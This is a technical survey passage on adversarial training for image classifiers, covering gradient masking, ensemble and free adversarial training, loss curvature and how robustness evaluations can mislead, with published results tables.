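Tramèr and colleagues compared the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. The degenerate solution goes beyond ordinary overfitting to the training attack, because the attack becomes worse at finding harmful perturbations. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) gave the same diagnosis and called the result pseudo-robustness.

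The argument establishes only that degenerate solutions exist. Whether training leads to them is a question for experiments.

### Measuring the damage to the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on Step-LL. For 1,000 random test images, they divided the loss caused by Step-LL by the loss caused by an iterated attack. A higher ratio means the one-step attack comes closer to matching the iterated attack.

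| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of the best loss found | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of the one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average norm of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The iterated attack may have missed the true maximum, so the real ratios could be even lower. Inception ResNet v2, a larger network trained the same way, showed a similar drop, from 17% to 8%.

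Even on the ordinary network, one step achieved less than a fifth of the best loss. That was enough to make the network misclassify 69.6% of the images, because cross-entropy keeps rising long after the predicted class changes.

If training had flattened the loss around each image, a single step would do little damage, but the gradient norms would have shrunk. They grew by 70%, which rules out flattening as the explanation for the model's resistance to single-step attacks. The gradients' direction also lost almost all resemblance to that of a multi-step perturbation. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp curvature very close to the image, where the attack computes its gradient. Further out, the loss rose in directions that this gradient did not indicate.

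The same thing happened on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues trained small networks on FGSM with ε = 0.3. They used the predicted label instead of the true one to avoid label leaking. The ratio still fell from 17% to 0% for one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% for another, so a network can mask its gradients without learning to infer the true label from the perturbation. The ratio for a fully connected network fell only from 49% to 16%, because the network stayed nearly linear, which makes the degenerate solution harder to reach.

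Randomly dropping input pixels during training also helped one MNIST network, which kept a ratio of 8%, compared with 1% without dropout. Tramèr and colleagues think the random mask made the training perturbations more varied. But dropout slowed training considerably and helped the other architectures only marginally.

### Transferred perturbations do more damage

Step-LL was more effective against the adversarially trained networks when the attacker did not know their weights, even though knowing the weights should not make an attack weaker. The table gives top-1 error rates on 10,000 ImageNet test images with ε = 16/256.

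| Network used to compute the perturbation | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error of trained Inception v3 | Error of trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Ordinary Inception v3 | – | 35.6% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% | 30.6% |

The trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Perturbations computed from its own gradient therefore added less than five percentage points of error, while those from Inception v4's gradient added about 14. On MNIST the gap could be much wider. One trained network had an error of 3.7% under its own FGSM perturbations and 29.3% under those from another architecture. The 2014 maxout network had shown a similar but smaller gap.

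Perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against other networks. They caused a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. If training had only taught the network to resist its own perturbations, they should have remained as effective against other networks.

Tramèr and colleagues identified the effect as gradient masking, a term from *SoK* (2016), a survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that gradient masking disrupts the attacker's search for a perturbation without moving the class boundaries much. A perturbation computed on another network can still push an input across those boundaries, because it does not depend on the masked gradient.

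One-step training gave some protection against transferred attacks. The most damaging attack in a wider set caused a 40.8% error rate on the Inception v3 trained this way, compared with 51.2% on the ordinary one. But the 26.6% error rate in the white-box test made the network look much safer than it was.

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can avoid it by computing the gradient a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

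x′ = x + α·sign(n), where n is Gaussian noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)), with α < ε

R+Step-LL targets the least likely class, so it uses that class as the label and subtracts the second step. Both attacks compute only one gradient. With α = ε/2, the setting used on ImageNet, each pixel value moves by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 in the direction set by the gradient, so it ends up either ε away from its original value or unchanged.

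For a linear loss with gradient g, this would waste half the budget. The random step changes the loss by zero on average, so the expected rise is (ε/2)‖g‖₁, half of what FGSM achieves. In practice the random step made the attack stronger on every ImageNet network tested, including the ordinary ones:

| Top-1 error, ε = 16/256 | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two steps toward the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
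| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The two-step attack computes an extra gradient on the original image. On the trained Inception v3, this gave a worse starting point than choosing a random sign for each pixel value (58.3% against 64.8%). Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This did not hold for the trained Inception ResNet v2, where the two-step attack remained slightly stronger.

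With the random step, white-box attacks were again stronger than transferred ones, as is normal. R+Step-LL caused a 64.8% error rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3 when computed on that network, and at most 34.0% when computed on another. Randomized perturbations generally transferred less well than those without the random step, so R+Step-LL is mainly useful to an attacker who has the model's weights.

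R+FGSM takes about as much computation as FGSM, so it seemed a natural choice for training too, but a first attempt on MNIST failed. After 100 epochs (passes through the training images), the network correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD. In 2020, Wong and colleagues got much better results from a similar attack by tuning the sizes of its two steps, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in an update to their paper.

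### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can weaken the attack it trains on only if its own weights produce the perturbations. Ensemble adversarial training therefore takes some of the perturbations from other, already trained networks whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues chose at random between the current network and one of the fixed networks, used it to compute Step-LL perturbations, and replaced half the images with perturbed versions. They otherwise followed the training procedure from the 2016 experiments.

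The fixed perturbations can be computed in advance, so a training step can take less computation on average than in ordinary one-step training. But the networks learned more slowly. Inception v3 needed 280 epochs instead of 187, partly because the batches were smaller and partly because the perturbations were harder to resist.

For testing, they transferred 20 attacks from three networks that had played no part in the training. These are the top-1 error rates at ε = 16/256:

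| Network and training | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Most damaging transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
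| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The best network lost only about seven percentage points of accuracy to the most damaging transferred attack. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 ensemble barely changed accuracy under transferred attacks, but it greatly reduced accuracy under white-box Step-LL because fewer of the training perturbations came from the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that separating the attack from the network during training helps more than varying the sources.

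Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking. Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the best loss found on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, compared with 7% after ordinary one-step training. The two-step attack again beat R+Step-LL.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could fool a network on the same image. If the loss is linear, k perpendicular perturbations that each change every pixel value by ε can raise it by an average of up to 1/√k as much as FGSM does. They built sets of up to 100 such perturbations around the signed gradient for 500 correctly classified images. With ε of 10 or more, they found no direction that fooled the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 for about 80% of images, but they found more than 90 such directions for most of the rest. The search depends on the gradient, so it may have found nothing only because the gradient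 was misleading. After ensemble training, only a small share of images had many directions that fooled the network.

None of this made the networks robust to white-box attacks. Error rates under R+Step-LL and the iterated least-likely attack stayed close to those of the 2016 network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported accuracy under the worst of several targeted attacks with budgets up to 16/255. Ensemble adversarial training had an accuracy of only 1.3%, slightly below that of the 2016 method.

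### The competition and stronger transferred attacks

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was entered in a public contest that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017. Entrants submitted attacks and defenses as programs, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense, with perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The network came first among 70 defenses in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on attacked images. The images were deliberately easy, and the network classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly.

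Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so entrants could compute white-box attacks on it. It ranked 56th of 107 defenses in the final round, according to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues. It averaged 77.3% accuracy, but only 1.9% against its most damaging attack. Most final submissions nevertheless built on the network. One submission, which randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, the highest worst-case accuracy in the contest. The overall winner averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against one attack.

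The contest also changed the standard for transferred attacks. FGSM, which the organizers supplied as a baseline, fooled the defenses 34.6% of the time, and the winning momentum attack did so 78.2% of the time. The winning attack combined the scores of eight networks, three of them ensemble-trained, and searched for one perturbation that would fool them all.

Tramèr and colleagues had offered a theoretical reason to expect protection against unfamiliar attacks. With enough training data, a model that resists the fixed networks' perturbations also resists a future attack, up to an error term that grows the more the new attack differs from the old ones. This term is small only if the attacks affect networks in similar ways, which nobody can check for an attack not yet invented.

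Later attacks were different enough to lower the accuracy of ensemble-trained networks. Kannan and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1% by transferring an iterated attack from a network trained on multi-step perturbations. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defenses. The method in *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) computes perturbations on residual networks, whose skip connections carry signals past some of the layers, and gives more weight to the gradient through those connections. It cut the best ensemble-trained network's accuracy to 22% at ε = 16/255. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) succeeded against three ensemble-trained networks 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of the time.

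In their 2020 update, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that multi-step training on ImageNet had superseded their method, ensemble training, even against transferred attacks. Ensemble training had removed much of the gradient masking, but a network with informative gradients can still be easy to fool.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found gradient masking in seven. They developed new attacks that defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. They left out ensemble adversarial training because it claimed security only against attackers who did not have the model's weights.

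They distinguish masking that a network learns, for which they cite Tramèr and colleagues, from masking that follows from the design of a defense. They call the designed form obfuscated gradients and describe three causes, each with a countermeasure:

- Shattered gradients come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defense unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
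- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense, and the attacker averages over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, which the attacker avoids by rewriting the problem in other variables.

Thermometer encoding was a direct attempt to apply the linear explanation of 2014 by breaking the network's near-linearity. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box iterated attack with perturbations of about 8/255. Transferred images lowered this to 67%, a sign of masking. Using a smooth approximation of the encoding, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Stochastic activation pruning, another defense,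 randomly switches off parts of the network. Its inventors had tested it with only a single gradient step, and an attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same perturbation size.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
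- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The Step-LL-trained Inception v3 clearly shows two of these signs, but only under one-step attacks. Transferred Step-LL examples fooled it more often than white-box ones, and in the 2016 tests a larger ε hardly lowered accuracy. The first sign is mostly absent, because 20 small steps fooled the network almost every time. Running PGD is therefore enough to expose this kind of masking, whereas many of the ICLR defenses also stopped standard iterated attacks.

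Researchers still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies them to a new defense, and *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats stronger transferred attacks as the primary sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that most such tests give only a yes-or-no answer, and proposes measuring the degree of masking. The ratio of one-step loss to the best loss found, which fell from 19% to 7% on ImageNet, was an earlier measure of that degree.

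## Loss curvature and the gap between one step and many, 2017 to 2020

Tramèr and colleagues found that one step on an ImageNet network without adversarial training achieved only 19% of the best loss they could find. FGSM therefore underestimates vulnerability even when no training method has distorted the gradients. This happens because its linear approximation ignores the curvature of the loss.

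### The second-order term

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the gradient changes as the image moves:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. Its entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope for pixel value i changes with pixel value j.

FGSM travels from x in the direction s = sign(g). After a fraction t of the full step, the loss has changed by

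Δ(t) = tε‖g‖₁ + ½ t²ε² sᵀHs

The first term is the linear estimate. If sᵀHs is negative, the loss rises more slowly as the step gets longer and may start to fall. The curvature term grows with ε² and the linear term with ε, so the linear estimate gets worse as ε grows.

Suppose the loss rises by Δ(t) = 4t − 3t² after a fraction t of the full step. The linear estimate for the full step is a gain of 4, but the actual gain is 1. The slope, 4 − 6t, reaches zero at t = 2/3, where the gain is 4/3. If the curvature is stronger, with Δ(t) = 4t − 5t², the full step lowers the loss by 1, although stopping at t = 0.4 would have raised it by 0.8. For this second function, four steps of length 0.25 that follow the sign of the current slope move t to 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, for a final gain of 0.75.

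In these examples the attacker could simply try FGSM with several smaller values of ε. That doesn't help when the direction is wrong. Partway along the path, the gradient is approximately

g + tεHs

so the sign for a pixel value reverses once the second term outweighs the first. Take two pixel values that can change by u and v, each between −1 and 1, and let the loss change by 2u + v − 2uv. The gradient at the original image is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both values fully and gains 1. But the slope for v is 1 − 2u, which turns negative once u exceeds 0.5. The best perturbation is u = 1, v = −1, with a gain of 3. Along FGSM's path the gain is 3t − 2t², which never exceeds 1.125. PGD with a step size of 0.4 starts out in the same direction, corrects the sign for v after two steps and reaches the best corner after seven.

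Curvature does no harm to FGSM if the signs stay the same, as they do in logistic regression.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the curvature of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and reveal nothing about larger distances. They therefore compared gradients a small but finite distance h apart:

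Hz ≈ [∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)] / h

They used such products to estimate the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large. The curvature dropped sharply after 20 more epochs of training on images made with DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the nearest class boundary.

They then attacked both networks with a budget of 4/255:

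| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM overstates the ordinary network's robust accuracy by almost 38 percentage points, but the fine-tuned network's by only about four. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because on the more robust network a simple attack works nearly as well as a complex one.

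They also derived bounds on the smallest L2 perturbation r* that changes the class, assuming two classes and an exactly quadratic loss. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the model errs, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. Then

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The upper bound has the same form, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖, where u is the unit vector in the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds coincide if the gradient points along u. In that case, with ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the distance to a mistake falls from 1 with no curvature to 0.5 when ν = 4. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the gradient and u was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

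If the loss curves upward, the model makes mistakes at smaller perturbations than the gradient alone would suggest. FGSM looks weaker than the best available attack when the loss curves downward along FGSM's path.

### Training on one step or several

Mądry and colleagues compared networks trained on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images. For MNIST they began with a tiny convolutional network and repeatedly doubled its size, with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet and a version ten times as wide, with ε = 8/255.

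The FGSM-trained networks overfitted to FGSM images at these budgets. They did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD, as in Wang and Zhang's later experiments on CIFAR-10. Training with PGD protected against both attacks. The wide CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, and the main MNIST network was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD.

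With a smaller ε, FGSM was a reasonable attack to train on, because the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to produce examples close to PGD's. The results also depended on network size. The smallest networks could learn from clean images, but with PGD training they learned nothing and gave every image the same label. Enlarging a network trained only on clean images raised its accuracy under one-step attacks, so a somewhat better FGSM result can occur without any defense.

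Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far such networks depart from linearity. Their measure is the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g |

For the two curves 4t − 3t² and 4t − 5t², with t between 0 and 1, γ would be 3 and 5. On real networks they estimated it with 50 gradient steps. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and tested it at 8/255 with a strong attack that tries every wrong class in turn:

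| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Typical size of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 0.1 |

This method provided no robustness with two steps but nearly all it could with four. Increasing the number of steps from four to 16 added only 0.23 percentage points. Clean accuracy was a poor indicator of failure because it was only a few points lower for the networks that failed completely. Later researchers often detected the same loss of linearity with gradient alignment, which compares the directions of input gradients at two nearby points.

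### Penalizing curvature directly

Low curvature might cause robustness or merely accompany it. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on attacked images. Their method, CURE, adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖², where z = s/‖s‖₂

The penalty is large when the gradient changes over a short distance in the FGSM direction. They chose this direction because the gradient tends to point where curvature is high, so they could avoid checking thousands of others. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, they tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

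| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the network's outputs, left it at 44.5%, so the robustness appears to be real. CURE achieved most of the robustness of PGD training, which is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness, and it used two backward passes per update instead of about ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or imperfect settings could explain the remaining gap.

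The result seems to contradict the 2014 claim that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Qin and colleagues provide a bound that helps to reconcile the two:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ |δ·g| + γ(ε, x)

A linear loss has γ = 0 but can still rise steeply, which FGSM exploits. Robustness therefore requires both γ and the linear term to be small. For an L-infinity budget, the linear term is at most ε‖g‖₁. The bound can't certify a network in practice, because computing γ exactly is as hard as finding the best attack.

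With cross-entropy, making γ small also limits the slope. Qin and colleagues show that, if a particular quadratic approximation is accurate,

|δ·g| ≤ √(2γ/p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the true class. Cross-entropy curves as the scores change, so when the model gives the true class a reasonable probability, the loss cannot be both steep and nearly straight over the whole budget.

Their training method, the local linearity regularizer (LLR), minimizes

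L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·g|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. Finding δ* takes gradient steps, just as an attack does, but two are often enough. On CIFAR-10, two-step adversarial training again ended with 0% robust accuracy, while using two steps to find the worst departure from linearity gave 44.5%, even with μ set to zero.

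On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues compared LLR using two steps with adversarial training using 30 steps. Both ran on 128 Google TPU cores, and the test used 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 4/255. LLR trained in seven hours and reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36 hours and 39.7% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% against 69.2%.

LLR's advantage disappeared at a perturbation budget of 16/255, where its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for a published adversarially trained network. LLR's clean accuracy was also 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, because some of their attacked images appeared to contain parts of objects from other classes.

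### When many steps are still too few

An iterated attack can also overstate robustness. Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing, which adds a penalty for any difference between a network's logits on a clean image and on its attacked version:

λ · (1/m) Σ ‖f(x_i) − f(x_i^adv)‖²

Here f gives the logits and m is the number of images in the batch. The aim was to train the network to treat the two versions as the same picture, not only to give them the same label. On ImageNet at 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under the strongest of several targeted attacks, compared with 3.9% for PGD training on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

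Their attacks took at most ten steps, each of at most 2/255. Reaching the edge of the budget takes eight steps of the maximum size, which leaves at most two to correct a bad start.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned the attacker's chosen label to 98.6% of the images. In plots, the loss close to the image was sometimes lower and bumpier than on an ordinary network. The attack needed more steps to get through this region but was just as successful.

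Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% figure was therefore not retested, but an evaluation limited to ten steps is weak support for it.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the test to two cheaper methods from the same paper. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Neither uses attacked images. On 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, they compared the usual 40 steps of size 0.01 with 200 steps of about 0.2, and then repeated the longer attack from 10,000 random starts:

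| Training | Usual PGD | Longer PGD | Longer PGD, 10,000 starts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

Almost all the apparent robustness of the first two methods came from the failure of the usual attack. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, also missed roughly half of the adversarial examples that the strongest attack found, so high accuracy under a gradient-free attack does not prove robustness either.

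Adversarial logit pairing remained robust on MNIST, but a released network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6% accuracy on attacked images. When Mosbach and colleagues added the pairing penalty to training entirely on attacked Tiny ImageNet images, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2.

The results with many restarts also show that Mądry and colleagues' observation that PGD reaches very similar losses from different random starts does not hold for every network. It described their own networks fairly well. On MNIST, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy under a 40-step attack only from 93.2% to 90.4%. With clean logit pairing, the loss had many local maxima of different heights, and for some images PGD caused a mistake only from a good starting point.

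### Checking an evaluation

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned failures like these into practical advice. They state plainly that FGSM should never be the only attack in an evaluation, because its purpose was to demonstrate linearity and many defenses stop it almost completely. Several of their checks apply directly to the gap between one step and many:

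- Compare the attacks image by image. An iterated attack that misses images on which FGSM succeeds is probably stuck or badly configured, even if its average success rate is higher.
- Double the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged. At 8/255 with steps of 1/255, attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defense required a million.
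- Vary the step size and use at least ten random starts.
- Plot accuracy against ε. It should fall steadily to the level of guessing, and on CIFAR-10 most images are already unrecognizable at ε = 0.2.
- Look for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, using a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images, and perturbations transferred from a similar network without the defense.
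- Run the same attack on the undefended network, where it should succeed.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could pass all their checks. The checks catch common mistakes but do not replace an attack designed for the particular defense.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* adds a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks to the signs of gradient masking. Among networks without masking, accuracy under FGSM predicted accuracy under AutoAttack well. Two networks trained on single-step attacks at 16/255 were clear exceptions. However, the ordinary ResNet-18, which had no defense, also had a gap of almost 38 points between FGSM and PGD. A large gap therefore means the FGSM figure is unreliable, but other checks are needed to establish whether training caused the problem.

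### FGSM as a security test in 2026

Researchers still use FGSM to test robustness. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, asked AI agents to audit the security of models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care. FGSM is the audit's primary gradient test and makes up 35% of the total score, more than any other part. The rest of the score covers privacy, calibration and a simple attack without gradients.

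Some of the audited models are collections of decision trees. Their outputs change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient. The agent therefore fits a logistic regression to 30% of the training data and uses its gradient to perturb 100 test cases. It then measures how much AUROC falls, where AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. The FGSM score is one minus this fall.

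An undefended logistic regression for breast cancer scored 0.004, so the perturbation reversed nearly all its rankings. This shows a serious weakness at the chosen ε, because even a simple attack proves vulnerability if it succeeds. The tree-based models trained on FGSM perturbations scored 1.0 on both datasets. Eniolade notes that the test cannot show whether these models really resist the attack or the logistic regression supplied directions that were irrelevant to them.

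Two of the three AI models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed the audit correctly in all 18 of their runs, so faulty execution is not the main concern. A perfect score shows only that one kind of perturbation failed, a kind the models had already trained on. Eniolade suggests also reporting how well the logistic regression performs on clean data, to indicate how closely it matches the target. A gradient-free search within the same ε would test the target itself.

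## Free and fast adversarial training, 2019 and 2020

Training with PGD produced networks that withstood strong attacks, but it took so much computation that few groups could try it on ImageNet. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 greatly reduced the computation needed for robust training. Free adversarial training and YOPO perform more attack steps for each gradient computation. FGSM-RS returns to a single gradient step, which most researchers had given up on, and starts it from a random point.

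### The cost of training

Training time depends roughly on three quantities:

training time ≈ weight updates × passes per update × time per pass

A pass is one run forward and backward through the network. Each weight update takes one pass in ordinary training, two in FGSM training, and K + 1 in K-step PGD training.

Measured training times are close to this count. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that ordinary training of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes, while training with seven-step PGD took 5,418, about seven times as long.

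On ImageNet, the same multiplication of compute put robust training out of reach for most laboratories. Kannan and colleagues needed about six days on 53 GPUs, or roughly 7,600 GPU-hours, to train an Inception v3 network with PGD. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) used 30 attack steps per update and 128 GPUs. Training took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 (roughly 4,900 GPU-hours) and 52 hours for a ResNet-152 (roughly 6,700 GPU-hours).

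### Free adversarial training

To find the weight gradient, backpropagation already carries derivatives from the loss back to the first layer. Going one step further, to the pixels, gives the input gradient at almost no extra cost. PGD training uses separate passes for the two gradients, while free adversarial training takes both from the same pass:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero before training starts.
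2. Load a batch of images x and run one forward and backward pass on x + δ. This gives the weight gradient g_θ and the input gradient g_x.
3. Update the weights: θ ← θ − τ·g_θ, where τ is the learning rate.
4. Update the perturbation: δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(g_x), −ε, ε).
5. Run the pass and both updates again on the same batch, until the network has trained on it m times.
6. Load the next batch and continue with the same δ.

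Each pass changes the perturbation only once, so the method replays each batch to build up a stronger attack. In the first replay, the network trains on perturbations left over from the previous batch, which were computed for other images. By the eighth replay, each perturbation has been changed seven times for its own image. Each change is one weight update out of date, because g_x is computed with the weights from before step 3.

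Replaying each batch m times would multiply the training time by m, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 4, a nominal 92 epochs becomes 23 passes through the dataset. The total number of weight updates and the training time are then the same as in ordinary training.

A network that trains on one batch many times in a row could forget what it learned from earlier batches. To measure this effect alone, Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on replayed batches of clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell as the number of replays, m, grew, but even at m = 16 it was higher than that of networks trained with seven-step PGD.

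The main CIFAR experiments used a wide ResNet and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy in this table is under 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 | 69.2% | 15.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 767 |
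| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 | 59.3% | 25.2% | 776 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 | 59.9% | 22.8% | 5,157 |

With m = 8, free training was slightly more robust than seven-step PGD training on both datasets and took about a seventh of the time. More replays lowered clean accuracy without adding robustness. The result at m = 8 varied little across five training runs, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 46.2% under a 100-step attack. In plots, the loss around test images was about as smooth as for the PGD-trained network, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

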